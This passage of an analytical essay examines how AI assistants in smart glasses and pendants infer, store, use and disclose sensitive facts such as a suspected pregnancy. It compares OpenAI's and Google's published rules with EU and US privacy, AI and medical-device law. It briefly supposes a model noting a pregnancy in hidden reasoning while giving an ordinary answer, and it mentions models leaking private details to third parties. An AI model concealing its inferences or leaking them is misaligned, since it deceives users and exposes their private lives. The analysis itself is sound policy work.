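OpenAI's Model Spec is clearer about warning people than about acting for them. In one example, a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house at night. The assistant should tell the user to call emergency services, but OpenAI considers it overstepping for the assistant to announce that it is contacting the police.

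That works if the user can make the call, but not if the wearer has collapsed. The document has no example of an unconscious user. Another root-level rule requires the assistant to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. Read literally, this would stop an assistant from calling an ambulance on its own initiative. The maker could solve the problem by asking each new owner whether the device may call for help and whom it should call.

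### Signs of a mental-health crisis

OpenAI has no general rule against its models inferring sensitive facts, and in some cases it requires them to. One of its examples is a user who has lost a job, cannot pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. Although the user has not mentioned suicide, OpenAI says the assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line or a mental-health professional, and it treats listing hardware stores as a violation.

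In another example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The assistant should encourage the user to rest and talk to someone, and should not search for flights. The example's heading mentions mania, but the good reply does not. Under a separate rule, the assistant should not provide diagnoses in conversations about mental health. The assistant therefore acts on a precise suspicion but speaks about it only in general terms, which lowers disclosure granularity.

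Under these rules, a serious enough harm can outweigh the guideline against personal comments. The rules are harder to apply to a pendant. The users in both examples address the assistant directly, while a pendant might pick up the same words from a joke, a song or a television drama. It might also rely on tone of voice, which models can misread. OpenAI asks for context that "strongly suggests" a credible risk, and overheard sound often won't meet that standard.

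### Google's rule on sensitive assumptions

Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". Gemini will still discuss such data with users who ask. Venkatachary repeats this aim in the document that lists Gemini's known errors.

Google's rule refers to assumptions, while OpenAI's guideline refers to observations and comments, so Google's could cover more, depending on what counts as making an assumption. On a broad reading, Gemini should not work out that the wearer may be pregnant unless she asks, and it would plan dinner as if the bottle were not there. On a narrower reading, it may suspect a pregnancy but must not act on the suspicion. On the narrowest reading, it must only avoid mentioning the pregnancy, so it could still leave out the sushi without saying why. Google gives no example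 that shows which reading it intends, and the wearer could not tell from a list of cooked dishes which one Gemini had followed.

Google also doesn't specify which topics its rule covers beyond health, the only example in the phrase "like your health". Religion and sexuality are obvious candidates. The Model Spec's traditional attire example gives at least some guidance on ethnicity and culture.

The exception for users who ask is easy to apply if the wearer says, "Could I be pregnant?" but harder if she says, "Why am I so tired?" She has raised her health but not a pregnancy, so bringing up the vitamins might still be a proactive assumption. Gemini could avoid the problem by listing common causes of tiredness, including pregnancy, as it might for other women her age.

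Google's sentence has no exception for emergencies. An assistant can still warn about a burning pan, since smoke is not sensitive data about the user. But if a wearer's speech suddenly becomes slurred, a warning that she may be having a stroke is an assumption about her health. Waiting for her to ask could make her miss a treatment that works only if it starts quickly. OpenAI's root-level rule on imminent harm gives its models a stronger reason to speak. The words "aims to avoid" may allow Gemini to warn her too, though it would be better for Google to state this explicitly.

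It is also unclear how the rule applies to Google's glasses, because Google wrote it for data from connected apps. Google's *Personal Intelligence* page describes the feature as optional, with users choosing which apps to connect. A user can disconnect her photo library, but she has no similar way to exclude her kitchen counter when it is in view of the glasses' camera. Venkatachary describes personal information, used with permission, as a "continuous stream of context" for every interaction. If a camera supplied part of that stream, Google would have to rely less on the user's choice of sources and more on limits on what Gemini infers and uses.

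### The rules and the six decisions

The next table compares the two companies' rules on the six decisions from the kitchen example. "No specific rule" means the Model Spec or Google's statements on Personal Intelligence do not address the decision directly.

| Decision | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| To sense | No specific rule | Users choose which apps to connect |
| To infer | No general limit, and some signs of crisis require it | Aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data |
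| To store | Said in 2024 that it steers ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless asked | Users can view and delete their chats |
| To use silently | Rules on honesty and fairness apply | Gemini tries to explain which personal information it used |
| To volunteer | No unrequested personal comments, except for serious danger | Discusses sensitive data if the user asks |
| To disclose onward | Needs the user's authorization | No specific rule |

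Device makers cover part of the first row with hardware settings. For example, Google requires other companies' apps to ask before using the camera on its glasses.

OpenAI's largest gap is in the row on inference. Its models treat a picture as information, not as a source of orders, so the assistant does not have to obey a note on the fridge. But OpenAI does not tell them to ignore what they notice in the background. Some of its models also reason in hidden text before they answer, and users see at most a summary of it. A model could write in that text that the wearer may be pregnant, then produce an ordinary list of recipes.

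### Silent use and honesty

OpenAI approves of an assistant silently using what it remembers about a user in at least one harmless case. A user asks who plays for the Giants, a name shared by several sports teams. The assistant remembers that the user supports the San Francisco Giants and lists that team's players. It doesn't explain how it chose, but the answer names the team, so a user who meant the New York Giants will notice and can correct it. A list of recipes without sushi doesn't show the wearer that anything was left out.

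This difference matters because the rule against lying covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. OpenAI also wants the assistant to be open about anything it knows or does that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Many people would be surprised to learn that the assistant in their glasses had assumed they were pregnant when it planned dinner.

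These rules can conflict. If the assistant leaves out the fish because of the bottle, honesty seems to require it to explain why, but the explanation would be an unrequested personal comment. The rule against lying has more authority than the guideline against such comments, so the assistant should in principle explain. The simplest way to avoid the conflict is not to use the inference.

The assistant could also state the practical assumption without the personal one, by saying "I've left out raw fish, but I can add some." In a similar example in the Model Spec, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the assistant assumes the city in New York, lists its colleges, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. The statement about fish would let the wearer correct the menu without revealing why the assistant changed it. If she then asked why, the assistant would have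 to answer truthfully, because OpenAI forbids even white lies meant to spare someone's feelings.

A root-level rule on fairness also limits silent use. When the assistant helps with a decision, it should ignore irrelevant details and not favor people because of protected traits. In OpenAI's example, two students named Mike and Maria submit the same proof and should get the same score. The rule applies whether or not the assistant mentions the trait. An assistant would violate it by recommending promotion more often for male voices than for female ones, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

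Under the fairness rule, if the wearer asks whether to apply for a demanding job, the assistant should not treat the vitamins it has seen as a reason to discourage her. The rule is less helpful for the dinner menu, where a pregnancy is relevant.

Google relies more on explanation to address silent use. It says Gemini will try to refer to or explain the information it took from connected apps, and users can ask if it does not. They can also correct the answer or have Gemini produce it again without personalization. If the wearer did this and sushi returned to the list, she would have some evidence that it had been left out because of a fact about her, although answers also vary by chance.

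The test is weaker on glasses because the picture of the counter may count as part of her request rather than as personal data from a connected app. If so, switching off personalization would not remove it. Explanations can also conflict with Google's other rule. "I left out sushi because I saw prenatal vitamins" would show the wearer exactly what Gemini used, but it would also express a sensitive assumption.

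### What the assistant may remember

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it said it was steering the system away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asked. That policy applies to what ChatGPT remembers, so it does not stop the model from using a health detail in the current conversation. The audit by Dash and colleagues showed that the policy has not worked perfectly.

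Under this policy, the kitchen assistant would drop its suspicion of a pregnancy once dinner was planned. This fits the earlier contextual integrity analysis, which supported deleting the inference after dinner. But the assistant could not gather evidence over time, so it might be just as unsure about the bottle every evening.

Remembering a user's corrections can also mean storing sensitive information. If the wearer says of the vitamins, "Those aren't mine, they're my sister's," and the assistant stores the correction, it keeps a note about her health and probably one about her sister's. If it doesn't store the correction, it may repeat the mistake. Google's example of a correction, that a user prefers window seats, is much safer to remember. For the vitamins, a narrower note such as "do not draw conclusions from this bottle" would prevent the mistake and reveal somewhat less, though anyone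 who read it could guess the reason.

A request to remember is also a less natural test for glasses than for a chatbot. A chatbot user can add "remember this" to a message, but someone wearing the glasses does not know which details the camera has caught, so she can hardly choose individually which ones to keep.

### Telling other people

OpenAI's rules are strictest about passing information to others. A root-level rule forbids the assistant to share private information without explicit authorization. Before it sends anything to another party for the user, it should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure is reasonable and within the scope of the request. If it is unsure, it should ask the user or not send the information. When it asks the user to confirm a sensitive action, it should explain what it will send and to whom.

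A request to book a table does not authorize the assistant to tell the restaurant about a pregnancy. It should leave the pregnancy out, or show the wearer the message before sending it. In tests, models have often failed to do this.

OpenAI clearly wrote the rule with documents and messages in mind. Its examples of private information include content the user has provided through messages, files or connected services. The wearer never told the assistant she is pregnant; the model inferred it. But the list is open-ended, and OpenAI tells the assistant to treat unclear content as confidential, so the assistant should protect an inferred pregnancy as it would one she had mentioned.

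The rule is harder to apply to speech, because the assistant normally treats the user as the recipient of its answer even though a guest may hear it. A few of OpenAI's examples do allow for other listeners. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should give a playful, noncommittal answer, partly because a parent may be listening with a child. In another example, a user interrupts a voice conversation to say goodbye to someone called Terry, and the assistant waits and then carries on. The goodbye gives the assistant some evidence about who is in the room, but OpenAI does not tell it to consider that evidence before mentioning something private.

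Another root-level rule protects third parties, such as the flatmate who may own the vitamins. The assistant must refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people. If the wearer asks whether her flatmate is pregnant, the assistant should not guess from the bottle. But because the rule concerns requests, it would not clearly cover an assistant that mistakenly congratulated the wearer on being pregnant and so revealed the flatmate's pregnancy. The flatmate would then have to rely on the much weaker guideline about personal comments.

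Under OpenAI's later principles, the assistant should encourage users aged 13 to 17 to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. This leaves the teenager to decide what to reveal, a decision the assistant would be making for them if it messaged a parent itself.

The company behind an assistant can also disclose what the assistant learns. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, so ChatGPT should not use a suspected pregnancy to push a paid plan. This rule does not govern what the company does with the data. OpenAI also does not want its models to report users to the authorities on their own initiative, but the company runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies. It may read a wearer's conversations even if her assistant never repeats them. After a person has reviewed a case, the company may refer an imminent threat of serious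 physical harm to the police.

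## What the law says about inferred facts

OpenAI and Google can change their own rules, but the law also limits what an assistant may do with a fact the user never stated. Suppose a woman suspects that the assistant in her smart glasses has recorded a guess that she is pregnant. She might ask whether the guess counts as her personal data, whether the company needed special permission to make it, and whether she can make the company show it to her. The answer to all three questions is usually yes in the European Union, but depends largely on the state in the United States.

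### Is an inferred fact personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information doesn't have to be true or come from the person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. An assistant's note reading "user is probably pregnant" is also an assessment, so the same reasoning would apply to it.

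The Court had interpreted "personal data" more narrowly in *YS* (2014). It held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration official's analysis of a residence application were the applicant's personal data, but the legal analysis itself was not. By analogy, a wearer could have a right to see the assistant's conclusion that she is pregnant but might not have a right to see all the reasoning behind it.

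California's Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. A state legislator asked whether this covered inferences a company had generated itself, and the attorney general's office said yes in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), with two conditions. The company must have drawn the inference from a kind of information the act lists, such as audio, visual or location data. It must also use the inference to build a profile, which means predicting a salient characteristic of the consumer.

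The second condition excludes some uses. In the opinion's example, a business works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to complete a delivery and then deletes it. Pregnancy is a personal characteristic in a way that a zip code isn't, so an inferred pregnancy might not be excluded even if the company used it only once. If the company had deleted the inference after dinner, though, it would have nothing to show the wearer.

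Bonta and Lee say the act covers information collected *about* a consumer, not just *from* one. This is their reply to companies that might argue they create inferences and do not "collect" them. They add that wrong or outdated inferences can be especially painful when they are about subjects such as pregnancy or addiction. California courts give weight to legal opinions like theirs but don't have to follow them.

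### Does a sensitive inference need special permission?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, or data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, unless an exception applies. The ban also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The obvious exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent to a specified purpose. Another allows processing to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically unable to consent, which could apply to a wearer who has collapsed.

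The leading case on indirect evidence is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022. Under a Lithuanian law, an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. The declarations could name a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The Court treated the publication as processing sensitive data. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the ruling extends Article 9 to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person". In its summary of the Court's reasoning, the law firm Wiggin notes that a narrower reading would have protected some kinds of sensitive data better than others.

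Two later rulings are closer to the example of the vitamins on the counter. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data about the customer, even though the medicines were only probably for the customer. A maker of glasses would therefore struggle to argue that it needed no permission just because the vitamins might belong to a flatmate.

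Read literally, these rulings could make almost any video of a home sensitive data, since one frame may show a medicine bottle, a crucifix and a political leaflet. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a narrower view in its 2020 guidelines on video devices, saying that footage falls under Article 9 when someone processes it to deduce sensitive facts. The Meta ruling makes it risky to rely on that distinction. The American scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference has made the category of sensitive data unworkable, and that the law should regulate harm and risk instead.

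For now, the safest course for a company is to ask for explicit consent during setup, before the camera has captured anything that the request could reveal.

#### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered narrowing Article 9 in 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. An early draft would have protected only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, that draft would still have protected the statement "I am Muslim", but not a pattern of visits to a health clinic. Article 9 would no longer have covered what a phone inferred about the woman who drives to the cancer center every weekday.

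The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal in November 2025. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, was "quite relieved".

The published proposal contains a new exemption for sensitive data left over in AI systems. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft from the member states, limits the exemption to data that is there incidentally and the company has tried to keep out. The draft excludes sensitive data that a system acquires directly while people are using it, so a company could not rely on the exemption for a picture its glasses had just taken.

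The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. Negotiations can start only after that. Until the institutions agree on a new law, Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it remain in force.

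#### Washington and California

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) is the American law that best fits the kitchen example. It covers health facts that a company derives from other information, including through "algorithms or machine learning", and it treats inferring a fact as collecting it. The state attorney general's guidance applies this to pregnancy predictions like Target's. The act also covers a precise location that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health services.

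A company needs the consumer's consent to collect such data, unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer has requested. A request for recipes probably would not meet that exception, because an assistant can suggest dinner without inferring a pregnancy. The exception would be more likely to apply if the wearer had asked whether a medicine was safe for her. Sharing the data requires separate consent, selling it requires a signed authorization, and consumers can sue.

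California has no comparable requirement for advance permission. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the business handles that information in order to infer characteristics about them. This right would not cover stored footage of the vitamins unless the company used it to profile her.

### Emotions and biometrics in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds rules for systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An emotion recognition system is meant to infer emotions or intentions from such data. A biometric categorization system uses the data to sort people into groups.

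| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban on categorizing individuals by biometrics to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Everywhere |
| High-risk requirements, such as testing and documentation | Emotion recognition, and biometric categorization by sensitive traits, where the act does not ban them |
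| Duty to tell people that such a system is operating | Professional users of either kind of system |

The bans have applied since February 2025. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed other deadlines in the act, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*.

Consumer ownership does not exempt a product from the act, and the maker has to comply as its provider. The wearer has no duties under the act as long as the use is personal and not professional. This leaves a gap in the last row of the table, because there may be no one who has to tell people that a privately owned pendant is reading moods, unless the company running the service also counts as a professional user.

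A pendant sold to recognize its owner's mood from tone of voice fits the EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. One that analyzes only a transcript probably does not, because text is not biometric data. It is less clear whether the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces covers a pendant that an employee buys and wears to work. The ban refers to workplaces rather than employers, so a literal reading could include it. But lawmakers justified the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work, which matters much less if the employer never sees the results.

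None of these biometric rules covers the vitamins, because a label on a bottle is not biometric data. The second ban's list of traits also doesn't include health or pregnancy, so the wearer would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Seeing an inference on request

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it is processing their data and get a copy. The company must also tell them why it is processing the data, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. It normally has a month to answer. Under EDPB guidance, this right includes data the company has inferred. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so a company might remove a note that the vitamins belong to the wearer's sister.

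In California, a business has 45 to 90 days to answer a request. Bonta and Lee concluded that the formula behind an inference might be a trade secret, but that the act requires the business to disclose only the result for the individual consumer. A business that withholds an inference as a trade secret has to prove that it is one, and a blanket claim of secrecy is not enough.

These rights help only people who think to ask. Making a formal request takes more effort than opening the review page that most participants in the simulated trial ignored. The right of access also does not require the company to show that an inference is sound.

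### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights to see, correct or contest inferences than they have over data they supplied. The Court had indicated in *YS* and *Nowak* that data protection law is not generally meant to check whether an assessment is right.

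Their proposal covers high-risk inferences. These include inferences that damage privacy or reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the source data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

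The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable. In the kitchen example, the company would have to justify using a cooking picture to infer a pregnancy. It could argue that the inference is relevant to planning a menu, but could hardly argue the same for recommending a film. If the assistant treated the pregnancy as a fact, the invented 42% would probably fail the third test.

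The GDPR already requires companies to process data fairly and keep it accurate, and the Court's rulings since 2019 have strengthened protection. But those rulings mainly determine when a company needs permission. A wearer who has clicked "I agree" still doesn't know whether the system is right 90% of the time or 40%.

Another objection is that an assistant may draw thousands of inferences a day, and its maker cannot write a justification for each. The maker could instead justify them by type, such as "pregnancy, from household objects", and publish error rates without revealing its code. Apple already publishes the sensitivity and specificity of its blood pressure alert.

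The word "reasonable" is harder to defend, because companies would write the first justification themselves and would have an incentive to find their own methods acceptable. Courts apply standards of reasonableness elsewhere, such as in negligence cases, but someone would have to bring a challenge first, and a wearer can't challenge an inference they never learn about.

Mainz would object at an earlier stage, because he thinks that inferring something from legitimately obtained information violates nobody's rights. His argument is more convincing for a passing thought than for a searchable note in a company's database. It also leaves open whether the company had a legitimate basis to begin with, which Wachter and Mittelstadt's first test addresses.

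### Is there a duty to volunteer inferences?

The privacy laws give users a right to see inferences on request, which lets them choose when to look. The laws do not require the assistant to volunteer those inferences.

| Law | In advance | On request | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Why the company uses the data | The user's data, including inferences | No duty to report each inference |
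| California privacy act | Categories of data and purposes | Inferences used to build a profile | No duty to report each inference |
| Washington health data act | A health data policy | Health data, including derived facts | No duty to report each inference |
| California and New York companion chatbot laws | In many cases, that the companion is an AI | Nothing on inferences | Crisis services, if the user expresses suicidal thoughts |

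The chatbot laws come closest to requiring an assistant to volunteer what it infers. An emotional-support pendant might count as a companion under these laws, and its maker would then need a procedure for referring users who talk about suicide to a crisis line. But this requirement depends on what the user expresses, and the assistant can give the crisis line's number without stating a conclusion about the user's mental health.

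None of these laws requires an assistant to tell its user about a suspected pregnancy, illness or religion. A general duty to do so would override the wishes of people who would rather not know. Ordinary negligence law is less predictable. A company that sold glasses as a stroke monitor might be liable if the glasses detected a stroke but didn't alert the buyer, because the buyer had relied on the company's promise.

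### When a health inference makes a product a medical device

When an assistant volunteers health warnings, a different legal question arises, which is whether its software counts as a medical device. American law defines a device largely by its intended use, and diagnosing "disease or other conditions" is one of the uses that qualify. The condition need not be a disease. The FDA regulates home pregnancy tests as devices, for example. The law exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. It also exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not similar software for patients.

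Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), whether a product is a medical device also depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it in its labels, instructions and advertising. Medical purposes include predicting a disease as well as diagnosing one. Software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device.

One remark about a mole would therefore probably not turn a pair of general-purpose glasses into a medical device, but advertising that they can spot melanoma probably would. Glasses designed to look for signs of disease may also count as a medical device, even if their maker promises nothing about health, because American regulators can consider a product's design as evidence of its intended use.

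Calling a feature "wellness" does not always exempt it from regulation as a medical device. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band that estimates blood pressure, arguing that such estimates are inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance for some low-risk wearables that estimate such measurements without presenting them as a diagnosis.

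These rules make "You could ask a doctor about that mole" legally safer than "That looks like melanoma". They also give the maker of a general assistant a reason to have it say nothing, because the company would need separate evidence for each condition the assistant named, like the evidence Apple has for its blood pressure alert.
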